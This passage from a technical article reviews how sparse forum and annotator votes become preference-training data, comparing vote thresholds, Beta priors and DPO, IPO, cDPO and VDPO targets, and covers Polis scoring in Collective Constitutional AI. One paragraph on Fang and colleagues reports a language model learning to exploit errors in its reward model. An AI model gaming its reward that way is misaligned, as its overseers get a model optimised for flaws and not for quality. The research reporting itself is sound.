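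To compare these rules, suppose that two answers had the same readers, that nobody voted down, and that every split of the votes between them was equally plausible beforehand. If the leader has a votes and the other answer has b, the leader's true share of their combined votes has the posterior Beta(a + 1, b + 1). The chance that this share is above one half is the chance that readers really prefer the leader. For the rules that use posting times, the table assumes that the leader came later:

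| Votes | Chance that readers prefer the leader | Logarithmic score | SHP | SHP, ratio above 2 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 62% | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| 1–0 | 75% | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| 14–10 | 79% | keep | keep | drop | keep |
| 4–1 | 89% | keep | keep | keep | drop |
| 10–5 | 89% | drop | keep | drop | drop |
| 170–100 | over 99.9% | drop | keep | drop | keep |

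The logarithmic score drops the most certain pair, 170–100, because both counts round to the same score. It keeps the least certain pair, 5–4, because those counts round to different scores. The ratio rule keeps only the 4–1 pair. LitBench's minimum removes two pairs that are better evidence than the 14–10 pair it keeps.

A dropped pair has no influence on training, and every remaining pair gets the usual target probability of 1. The threshold therefore acts like an infinitely strong prior that holds pairs below it at 50%, and like no prior for pairs above it. Under LitBench's rule, a single vote can make this difference, since the rule drops a 13–10 pair and keeps a 14–10 pair. A team could instead set its threshold on the chance in the second column, which would at least put the pairs in a sensible order, but graded labels would avoid the jump.

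### Whether narrow gaps hurt

Wang and colleagues tested whether pairs with nearly equal votes make bad training data. They sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in net votes, trained a separate model on each group, and measured how often each model picked the better response on five benchmarks. One benchmark, PPE-Human, uses the choices of Arena users, and another, PPE-Objective, uses questions with checkable answers. The other three mix subjects such as chat, reasoning and safety.

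| Benchmark | Gap of 1–2 votes | Gap of 3–5 | Gap of 6–10 | Gap of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

They concluded that the gap doesn't affect performance. That is fair for the overall average, which stays between 70.3 and 71.3, but scores on individual benchmarks vary more. Models trained on the narrowest gaps scored about five points lower on RewardBench than those trained on the widest, and about four points higher on RM-Bench. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell whether these differences are real. The choice of forum mattered more. With 800,000 pairs from each, models trained on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora scored 84.4, 77.0 and 69.0 on RewardBench.

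Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different kind of gap. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose between two chatbot replies. Each pair has one label, so there are no vote gaps to measure. Instead, they trained a reward model on all the pairs, used it to score both replies in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest score differences. They then trained new reward models on what remained, and language models on those rewards. GPT-4 judged how often the results beat the dataset's preferred replies:

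| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The filter worked best when it kept 40% to 60% of the data. The last two columns show the best of several subset sizes, which inflates both scores. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full data by more than four points, so some of the variation must be chance. Still, the filter beat both alternatives on all three models and with DPO.

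Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest differences, and less than half the time on the 20% with the smallest.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. If a share p of annotators would prefer the first reply, an ideal loss would give weight p to that label and 1 − p to the opposite one. Ordinary training gives all the weight to one label, which is nearly right only when p is close to 1. But a lone annotator chooses the less popular reply with probability 1 − p, so over many similar pairs, the first reply is chosen in about a share p of them. Close pairs add random error, but more data can reduce it.

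### What could reconcile the results

The volume of data is probably part of the explanation. Suppose a label is right with probability q, its errors are random, and a model can predict preferences only weakly. The pair then carries about (2q − 1)² as much information as one with a perfect label. At q = 0.7 that is 0.16, so about six such pairs carry as much information as one perfect pair. Wang and colleagues had 15 million pairs in total, enough to make up for that loss, but a team with 40,000 might not have enough. Wang and colleagues don't report how many pairs each gap group had, so a larger group of narrow gaps could also have made up for noisier labels.

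Discarding too many pairs also hurts performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of choosing response pairs with large score differences. After discarding 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of method made almost no difference. After discarding 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks. The paper suggests that some harder pairs are useful, but the drop could also come from having too few pairs.

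Vote gaps also differ from reward differences because, like net votes, they grow with the audience. Suppose that 3% of readers upvote one answer and 2% upvote another. With 100 readers, the expected totals are 3 and 2, and when the answers don't tie, the better one leads about 70% of the time. With 5,000 readers, the expected totals are 150 and 100, and the better answer almost always leads. The expected gap grows from 1 to 50, although the difference in quality is the same. A reward model's score difference depends on the model's judgement, not on how many people read the answers.

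That judgement may matter mainly because it finds wrong labels. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove forum pairs in which it scored the losing answer higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4 to 84.9. Among the remaining Stack Exchange pairs, the size of the reward difference mattered little, with RewardBench scores between 84.3 and 85.7 in every group. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, removed pairs with small reward differences whichever reply the annotator had chosen, and many of those labels were close to random. Small differences may therefore do little harm as long as the label is correct.

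Wang and colleagues nevertheless advise against this filter. Models trained only on the rejected Stack Exchange pairs scored just 16% to 20% on RewardBench, so those pairs taught a consistent preference in the opposite direction. They argue that the filter makes a new model copy the old one's preferences, and that the disagreements reflect real human preferences. The large improvement on Quora is a reason to doubt that they always do, although the benchmarks may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model.

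The two teams also measured different outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured how often a reward model picks the better response. Lin and colleagues also found little difference between filtered and random data on that measure, but they saw gains after training language models on the rewards. Filtered data produced larger reward margins, which can push a language model further from its starting point unless researchers adjust the penalty for drifting. This could explain part of the improvement. A cleaner test would use one forum, keep the number of pairs and the total votes per pair fixed, vary only the gap, and measure both outcomes.

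In LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that far more data didn't make up for looser rules for choosing pairs, because looser rules introduce systematic errors that don't average out. They trained small reward models on two larger sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Without the rule that the winner must come later, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With that rule but no correction for length, it reached 70%, and the model was strongly biased toward longer stories. Training on the much smaller LitBench set, in which the winner is the longer story as often as the shorter one, gave higher accuracy than either. That set has some advantage because the test stories went through the same filters. We also can't learn much about vote gaps from the experiment, because the larger sets used them too.

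Current projects differ in whether they favor pairs with a clear winner. In its main experiments, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) keeps a pair only if its rewards differ by more than 0.2. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a minimum difference, then takes the four pairs with the largest differences for each instruction. *RightDiff* (2026) does nearly the reverse when it trains a reward model by reinforcement learning. It uses 5,000 pairs that the model judges correctly in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes pairs the model already handles and pairs it nearly always gets wrong, some of which probably have bad labels.

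### When votes teach the wrong preference

Even reliable votes may not teach a model to judge the responses it will meet. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, collected 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, each with at least one pair of answers in which the winner had 30% more upvotes. Their training loss asked for a larger score difference when the vote ratio was larger, using the margin

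log₁₀(winner's votes / loser's votes)

A lead of 10 to 1 thus asks for a margin of 1, and so does a lead of 1,000 to 100.

They then had at least three people judge each pair of language-model answers to difficult research questions. A 220-million-parameter model trained only on votes agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of comparisons, but the model agreed with them in only 28%. Random errors in the votes would push agreement toward 50%, not below it, so the model must have learned something that counted against the answers people preferred.

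Rosset and colleagues suspect three causes, which are differences in style between human and machine writing, noise in the votes, and a lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. Their later experiments support the first. Adding answers to related but different questions as bad examples lowered agreement to 34.2%. Adding pairs of ChatGPT answers, one written with search results and one without, raised it to 56.5%, and the full mixture of training pairs reached 66.8%. Forum votes on human answers provide no examples of machine writing. The top-voted human answers also aren't always the best available, since annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to them by 57% to 43%.

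Larger models seem to learn more from the same kind of votes. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on Stack Exchange votes, agreed with Arena users about machine-written responses 62.8% of the time. Fein and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reward model rank stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and crowd workers tended to agree with its choices. But these studies differ in more than model size, so a team using forum votes should check its own reward model. If people compare 300 pairs of responses from the language model that the team plans to train, the measured agreement will usually be within six percentage points of the true rate, which is close enough to distinguish 38% agreement from the 50% expected by chance.

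## Set the training target for thinly voted pairs

After using vote thresholds to select training pairs, a team has to choose a target probability for each one. Standard DPO sets it to 1 for every pair, whether the winner led by 1–0 or by 101–9. Several methods lower that target, and vote-based preference optimization calculates it from the votes with a beta prior.

### A push that never stops

DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its reward margin for a winning response w and a losing response l is

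d = β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]

Here π and π₀ are a response's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss is −log σ(d). It falls as the margin d grows, with a slope of size 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The slope never reaches zero, so the loss is lowest at an infinite margin, just as an undefeated item has an infinite Bradley-Terry score.

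β is supposed to control how far the model drifts from its starting point, but it can't limit an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a model that can produce only two responses and starts out equally likely to choose either. If the data always prefer the first, DPO ends up choosing it 100% of the time for any β.

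Few votes make this worse. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three voters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that separate reward models are less affected because researchers regularise them, which keeps their scores finite. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability separately, every solution that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair. β affects only how fast training gets there. Because the loss depends only on the winner's probability relative to the loser's, some of these solutions give both responses almost no probability and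 favour responses that nobody rated. Real models can't adjust each response separately, but Fisch and colleagues think the example is closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and most pairs have one or a few labels.

### Fixed limits on the margin

The simplest remedy is label smoothing, which assumes that a fixed share ε of the labels are wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies it to the DPO loss:

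−(1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d)

The gradient of the second term now opposes that of the first. The two cancel when σ(d) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In the units used here, it minimises (d − ½)², so the target for every margin is one half. In the example with two responses, the model would produce the preferred one 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.1, so β again controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. Their experiments used only three or four possible responses and no language models. DPO drove the probability of a response that had never won to zero at every β they tried, while IPO kept it closer to its starting value when β was large.

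Fisch and colleagues instead take their targets from a separate reward model. They train the language model to match the difference between the two responses' rewards, which is finite if the reward model is well regularised. Their method worked about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

Label smoothing and IPO stop the margin from growing forever, but they treat the 1–0 pair and the 101–9 pair alike. With ε = 0.1, cDPO sets the target at 90% for both, which is reasonable for 101–9 but very confident for a single vote. With ε = 0.3, the target is 70%, which suits the single vote better but discards much of the evidence in the 101–9 pair.

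Training on each vote separately doesn't solve the problem either, because the pair with less evidence would get the larger margin. The nine dissenting votes would limit the 101–9 pair's best DPO margin to ln(101/9), or 2.42. The 1–0 pair has no dissenting votes, so its best margin would still be infinite.

### A target that depends on the votes

Cho and colleagues add imaginary votes to each pair. Let t be the share of people who would prefer response 1. Since it makes no difference which response comes first, they use a symmetric prior, Beta(c, c), which amounts to c imaginary votes for each response. In the terms used earlier, the prior mean is one half and the prior strength is 2c. After v₁ real votes for response 1 and v₂ for response 2, the posterior mean is

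t̂ = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

VDPO, the DPO version of their method, uses this as the target probability:

−t̂ · log σ(d) − (1 − t̂) · log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − t̂, so the best margin satisfies σ(d) = t̂. Solving for d gives

d = ln(t̂/(1 − t̂)) = ln((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c))

This is finite for any positive c, even when nobody voted for the loser. Here are the best margins for some vote counts, including three pairs from the sugar thread:

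| Votes | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 3–0 | 2.40 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| 15–14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 14–9 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 101–9 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 1.77 |

The value of c largely determines how much a single vote counts. When c is 0.3, the margin for the 1–0 pair is 61% of the margin for the 101–9 pair. This falls to 30% when c is 1 and 5% when c is 10. The 101–9 margin itself falls by only about a quarter as c rises from 0.3 to 10.

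Training often stops before margins reach these values, so the first steps matter too. At a margin of zero, the push is t̂ − ½. With c = 1, this is 0.17 for the 1–0 pair and 0.41 for the 101–9 pair, compared with 0.5 for both in standard DPO. With c = 10, the push for the 1–0 pair falls to 0.02.

Even a modest margin can greatly change the relative probability of two responses while changing the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) only slightly. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's changes by a factor of ((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c))¹⁰. For a single vote and c = 1, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the whole change were spread evenly over a winner's hundred tokens, each would become about 7% more likely.

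VIPO, the IPO version, replaces IPO's fixed margin of ½ with t̂ − ½. With c = 1, the margin is 0.17 for the 1–0 pair and 0.41 for the 101–9 pair.

VDPO uses the vote counts only to set the target and gives every pair the same total weight in the loss. A full Bayesian calculation for isolated pairs would multiply each pair's loss by v₁ + v₂ + 2c. This would leave each pair's best margin unchanged, but when similar pairs disagree, the 101–9 pair would have 37 times as much influence as the 1–0 pair. Equal weights may be safer for forum votes, because herding makes a hundred votes much less informative than a hundred independent ones.

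### Tests on Reddit votes

Cho and colleagues trained two language models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, on Stanford's Reddit data. They used β = 0.1, c = 1, one pass through the data and at most five pairs per post. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model on two sets of prompts. One had 20 prompts from each of the 18 forums, and the other had 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a general set of instructions. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won:

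| Method | Pythia, Reddit | Pythia, AlpacaFarm | LLaMA, Reddit | LLaMA, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 32.7 |
| IPO | 50.9 | 56.4 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 49.5 | 51.6 | 42.3 | 35.0 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| VDPO | 53.4 | 57.1 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| VIPO | 54.8 | 56.5 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Error (±) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

For Pythia, VDPO's advantage over DPO is about one point on AlpacaFarm and half a point on the Reddit prompts, both smaller than the errors. For LLaMA, it is 23 points on AlpacaFarm and 10 on Reddit. But DPO had made LLaMA much worse than its starting model, so most of that gain comes from avoiding a failed training run. cDPO with ε = 0.3 doesn't use the vote counts but still recovers 19 of the 23 points. The remaining three are a better estimate of what the vote counts add for LLaMA. For Pythia, VDPO beats the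 same version of cDPO by seven points on AlpacaFarm, so varying the target between pairs does seem to help somewhat.

The training curves fit this explanation. LLaMA's reward margin kept growing under DPO but levelled off under VDPO. Cho and colleagues also tested robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects for a fixed rate of wrong labels by subtracting a multiple of the loss for the opposite label. On an isolated pair, this correction keeps pushing the margin up at a rate that never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.75 for ε = 0.3. With ε = 0.3, LLaMA won 27% of the AlpacaFarm comparisons, fewer than with DPO.

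VIPO scored slightly below IPO for LLaMA on AlpacaFarm, although Cho and colleagues write that their methods consistently outperform the others. They also report win rates adjusted for length, because GPT-4 tends to favour long responses. After that adjustment, none of the methods beat LLaMA's starting model on either set of prompts. VDPO's adjusted rates were 41% on Reddit and 50% on AlpacaFarm.

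The team also varied c for Pythia, using the AlpacaFarm prompts. The table adds the targets for two pairs of scores:

| c | Target for 3–2 | Target for 101–9 | Win rate (± 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.589 | 0.916 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.911 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.854 | 53.1% |
| 30 | 0.508 | 0.771 | 48.3% |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.648 | 50.5% |

The eight-point drop in win rate from c = 1 to c = 0.3 is suspicious. Stanford included only comments with a score of at least 2, so the pair with the fewest votes is 3–2. With that minimum, changing c from 1 to 0.3 never moves a target by more than 3.3 percentage points, which seems too small a change to cause the drop. More likely, repeated training runs with the same c vary by more than the reported error, which seems to include only variation from the choice of prompts. If so, we can't learn much about the best c from the sweep.

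The choice of c = 1 also makes the main Pythia result look better than it should, because the sweep and the main comparison used the same prompts. The 57.1% in the two tables is the same result. If all five settings were equally good, the best would still score about 1.7 points above their average by luck, which is more than VDPO's advantage over DPO. The LLaMA results are less affected because the sweep used only Pythia.

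Reddit scores also fit the binomial model behind the prior poorly, because nobody chose between the two comments directly. If 3% of readers upvote one comment and 2% upvote the other, the first gets about 60% of the upvotes, but the share of readers who would choose it in a direct comparison might be 55% or 90%. Cho and colleagues also count each comment's automatic point as a vote, so with no downvotes, c = 1 effectively adds two imaginary votes to each side.

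A large c also concentrates training on the most popular posts. In one of their examples, a question about why water feels different on the head and body, the top comment scored 6,018 and the next two scored 21 and 9. With c = 1, the best margin is 5.6 between the first two comments and 0.8 between the last two. With c = 100, these margins fall to 3.9 and 0.1.

### AI scores as imaginary crowds

The other dataset in these experiments, UltraFeedback Binarized, has no votes. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and Cho and colleagues converted a score of s into 2^s votes. A score of 9 becomes 512 votes and a score of 8 becomes 256, although both scores come from the same AI judge.

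The prior hardly matters with numbers this large. The target for 9 against 8 is 0.666 with c = 1 and 0.662 with c = 10. The prior still has a strong effect at the bottom of the scale, where the target for 2 against 1 is 0.625 with c = 1 and 0.538 with c = 10. GPT-4's preference may be no more certain at 9 against 8 than at 2 against 1, but the formula treats the 9–8 pair as if it had 128 times as many votes.

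For high scores, the best margin is close to (s₁ − s₂) · ln 2, or 0.69 per point. Changing the base of the exponent from 2 to 3 would raise it to about 1.10 per point, while changing c would have almost no effect. A team with scores like these could set the margin per point directly and leave out the votes.

When trained on this data, Pythia had higher win rates with VDPO than with DPO, at 57.4% against 50.1% on prompts from the dataset and 56.9% against 53.9% on AlpacaFarm. But the dataset prompts came from the training data. VDPO's responses were also about half as long as DPO's, and adjusting for length reverses the AlpacaFarm result, to 56.6% for VDPO and 58.1% for DPO. The experiment suggests that larger margins for larger score differences can help, but it provides little evidence about how to treat pairs with few votes.

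### Three or four annotators per pair

Annotated preference data fits the model better, because each annotator compares the same two responses. The counts are small enough for the prior to matter:

| Votes | Majority label | Share of votes | Target, c = 1 | Best margin, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 4–0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
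| 2–2 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Training on the majority label treats a 2–1 pair as certain. Using the share of votes as the target corrects that, but unanimous pairs still get a target of 1, which pushes the margin between the two responses to grow without limit, even though three annotators often agree by chance.

Most recent methods that use several votes per pair take the raw vote share as the target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does so deliberately, to reproduce the observed shares rather than treat disagreement as noise. But with three annotators, some of the variation in those shares is noise even if every annotator's opinion is equally valid. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also averages the votes, then adds regularisation when the average is between 0 and 1. A pair with one vote always averages 0 or 1, so the method treats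 its label as ground truth and trains on it with the ordinary DPO loss. It regularises a pair split 70 to 30, even though that pair has far more evidence than the one with a single vote.

Other teams remove the doubtful pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators rate how much better one response was, from slightly to much, with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar ratings and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. A pair would be dropped if two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, though a graded target of 0.6 could have kept it.

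They also found that multiplying each pair's loss by its strength of preference, from 1 to 3, raised a 70-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench from 91.5 to 92.7. Asking instead for a larger margin on stronger preferences gave no improvement. Neither change sets a finite limit on the margin, though. Multiplying the loss makes the margin grow faster on strong preferences, but the loss is still lowest when the margin is infinite.

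The clearest recent comparison of vote shares and majority labels comes from Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained reward models both ways on the same data and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a set of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. These results are for a model with 3 billion parameters:

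| Training data and label | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote share | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote share | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares instead of majority labels didn't consistently improve accuracy. With MultiPref as the training data, vote shares raised accuracy on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. They gave better probabilities on PPE-P, where preferences are often close, although only the model trained on MultiPref beat a constant prediction of 50%. After training on MultiPref, majority labels did better on RewardBench, perhaps because many RewardBench pairs have a clearly wrong response, so overconfidence does little harm.

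The difference was larger when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. They scored the results with a stronger reward model. With majority labels, quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward. With vote shares, there was no such rapid decline. The two kinds of label performed about equally well when the reward models were used only to pick the best of several finished responses. The experiment covers one training set and one small language model, but it suggests that overconfident labels do more harm when training repeatedly adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.

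Fang and colleagues point out a limit of all graded targets in a Bradley-Terry model. A margin near zero could mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. Adding imaginary votes introduces a third possibility, that hardly anyone voted. Their solution predicts both the average reward and its variance, using extra quality labels from other AI models. It scored higher than the other reward models on most tests, but the extra labels gave it information that those models didn't have.

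### Choose c from how often annotators agree

A team doesn't have to guess c or choose it from win rates. Under the Beta(c, c) prior, the target for a pair with one vote is (1 + c)/(1 + 2c). This is the chance that a second annotator would agree with the first. If A is the measured rate of agreement between two annotators, then

A = (1 + c)/(1 + 2c), so c = (1 − A)/(2A − 1)

This is empirical Bayes with a symmetric prior. Agreement of 67% gives c = 1, 81% gives 0.3, and 52% gives 10. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite two measured rates. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives c = 0.6. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time, which gives c = 1.4, though this is agreement between two groups rather than within one. Cho and colleagues' default of c = 1 falls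 between these two values, so it is a sensible starting point for annotated pairs, even though their sweep is weak evidence for it.

Only a random sample of pairs needs a second vote. If two annotators agree on 70% of 500 pairs, the estimate of c is 0.75, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The target for a single vote would then be about 66% to 74%. This method needs independent votes on the same pair, so it doesn't work for Reddit scores.

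The prior could also be centred on an existing model's prediction instead of 50%. If the model predicts that a share μ of people will prefer response 1, the target becomes (v₁ + mμ)/(v₁ + v₂ + m), where m is the prior strength. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) similarly uses human evaluators' labels for the pairs they have labelled and a model's predicted probability as the DPO target for the rest. However, the new model may copy the old one's mistakes where votes are scarce.

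### When the model already pools the votes

The best-margin calculation treats each pair as if the model learned it separately. But a language model shares its parameters across all pairs, so it can combine single votes from many similar ones. Suppose that thousands of pairs compare a polite answer with a curt one, that 80% of people prefer the polite answer in each, and that each pair has one vote. The standard label will be the polite answer in 80% of the pairs. A model that learns the general pattern without memorising individual pairs will correctly predict 80%, which is a margin of 1.39.

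With c = 1, the targets for the polite answer are 2/3 in 80% of the pairs and 1/3 in the rest. Their average is

0.8 · 2/3 + 0.2 · 1/3 = 0.6

The same model would now predict 60%, with a margin of 0.41. The imaginary votes discounted evidence that was strong in combination. In general, if each pair has n votes and a share p of people prefer the polite answer, the average target is (np + c)/(n + 2c), which is closer to one half than p is.

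*Judging with Confidence* (2025) relies on this kind of pooling to train AI judges that report what share of people prefer each response. Most datasets have too few raters per pair to measure those shares reliably, but with a suitable scoring rule, training on single labels still leads to the right probabilities on average. When a pair has several labels, using the share that favors each response as the target makes training less noisy. The paper's tests used ten labels per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of from people.

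The best c for training may therefore be smaller than the one estimated from annotator agreement. A model that passes over the data once mostly learns general patterns, so it needs little help from the prior. The prior matters much more when the model makes many passes, because it can then memorise individual votes. This may be one reason fixed smoothing helped LLaMA a great deal and Pythia not at all, although the experiments didn't test this explanation.

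A team can check by training with several values of c, including zero, and measuring the log loss on votes for pairs left out of training. If the model already pools well, a large c will make its predictions underconfident and raise the loss. If the model has memorised individual votes, c = 0 will make its predictions overconfident. The team should repeat at least one setting with a different random seed, since the sweep on Reddit data suggests that two runs with nearly the same targets can differ by several points.

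## Check whose feedback the prior discounts

Some groups of responses get far fewer votes than others, so a shared prior moves their scores much further. For example, responses in a widely spoken language might get twenty votes each and those in a smaller language three. If a team keeps only responses that score above a cutoff, the prior effectively sets a minimum vote count, and every response in the smaller language can fall below it, however good it is.

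### From a prior to a minimum vote count

A response with n votes, all favourable, has a Bayesian average of (n + mμ)/(n + m). To reach a cutoff t, it needs

n ≥ m(t − μ)/(1 − t)

The Wilson lower bound for the same response is n/(n + z²), so it needs

n ≥ z²t/(1 − t)

Rounded up to whole votes, the minimums are:

| Cutoff | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(8, 2) | μ = 0.8, m = 41.7 | Wilson, z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
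| 0.80 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 10 | 42 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 30 | 126 | 73 |

These figures assume that a response has no votes against it. Under any of the three priors, each vote against it adds t/(1 − t) to the number of favourable votes it needs to reach the cutoff t. At a cutoff of 0.85, that is about 5.7 more votes.

Suppose true approval rates follow Beta(8, 2) in both languages, and the team uses exactly that prior with a cutoff of 0.85. About 40% of the responses in each language have a true rate above the cutoff. In the language with twenty votes per response, a response needs at least 18 favourable votes to pass, and 36% of responses get them. In the language with three votes per response, the highest possible score is 11/13, or 0.846, so none pass.

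The individual scores are correct, since a response with three favourable votes out of three has an expected approval of 84.6%. But three votes can't move any score far enough from the prior mean of 0.8. A cutoff below the prior mean has the opposite effect. If the team discards only responses scoring below 0.75, it keeps 87% of those with three votes and 73% of those with twenty, so more of the smaller language's bad responses get through. Training targets based on votes discount the same groups even without a cutoff.

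### Polis and a public constitution

Polis is an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own, as in a wiki survey, but judge one statement at a time. It sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted and looks for statements that every group likes. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a statement's score is a product over the groups:

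score = product over groups of (agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2)

Each factor is a Bayesian average with one imaginary vote each way. Multiplying the factors lets one opposed group hold a statement down even when all the others support it, which is the purpose of the score. But the imaginary votes give a group that has barely voted some of the same power. Suppose that 90 of the 100 voters in group A agree with a statement, for a factor of 0.892. The score then depends on group B:

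| Group B | Factor for B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 agree | 0.864 | 0.770 |
| 2 of 2 agree | 0.750 | 0.669 |
| no votes | 0.500 | 0.446 |
| 0 of 2 agree | 0.250 | 0.223 |

If nobody in B votes, the statement loses half its score, just as it would if many voters in B had split evenly. Dividing the same people into more groups also lowers the score, because each group gets its own two imaginary votes. If forty people all agree with a statement, it scores 0.98 when they form one group, 0.91 with two groups of twenty, and 0.71 with four groups of ten.

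In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used these scores to choose principles for training a language model. They asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates and unusable entries. Polis's method sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution (list of principles) that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. That put the effective cutoff at 0.723, only slightly above the median score of 0.70.

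Their formula shows the product but not how they estimated each group's rate. If they used Polis's usual imaginary votes, a statement would need at least two votes from each group to pass. A single vote from one group gives a factor of at most 2/3, and support from the other group can't raise the product above that.

The imaginary votes probably mattered little for most statements, because the average was about 139 votes per statement. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups has a product of 0.72 before smoothing. If 90 people from one group and 49 from the other voted on it, roughly in line with the groups' sizes, smoothing lowers the score to 0.70. With 20 votes from each group, the score falls to 0.67. Since the team took a fixed number of ideas, an equal drop for every statement would not change the selection, but a statement with fewer votes than its rivals would fall relative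 to them. Statements that participants added late are the most likely to have been affected, because fewer people remained to vote on them.

As an alternative to a cutoff, Huang and colleagues mention keeping every statement and using its score to set how often training uses it. A statement with few votes would then lose some influence instead of all of it.

### Community Notes

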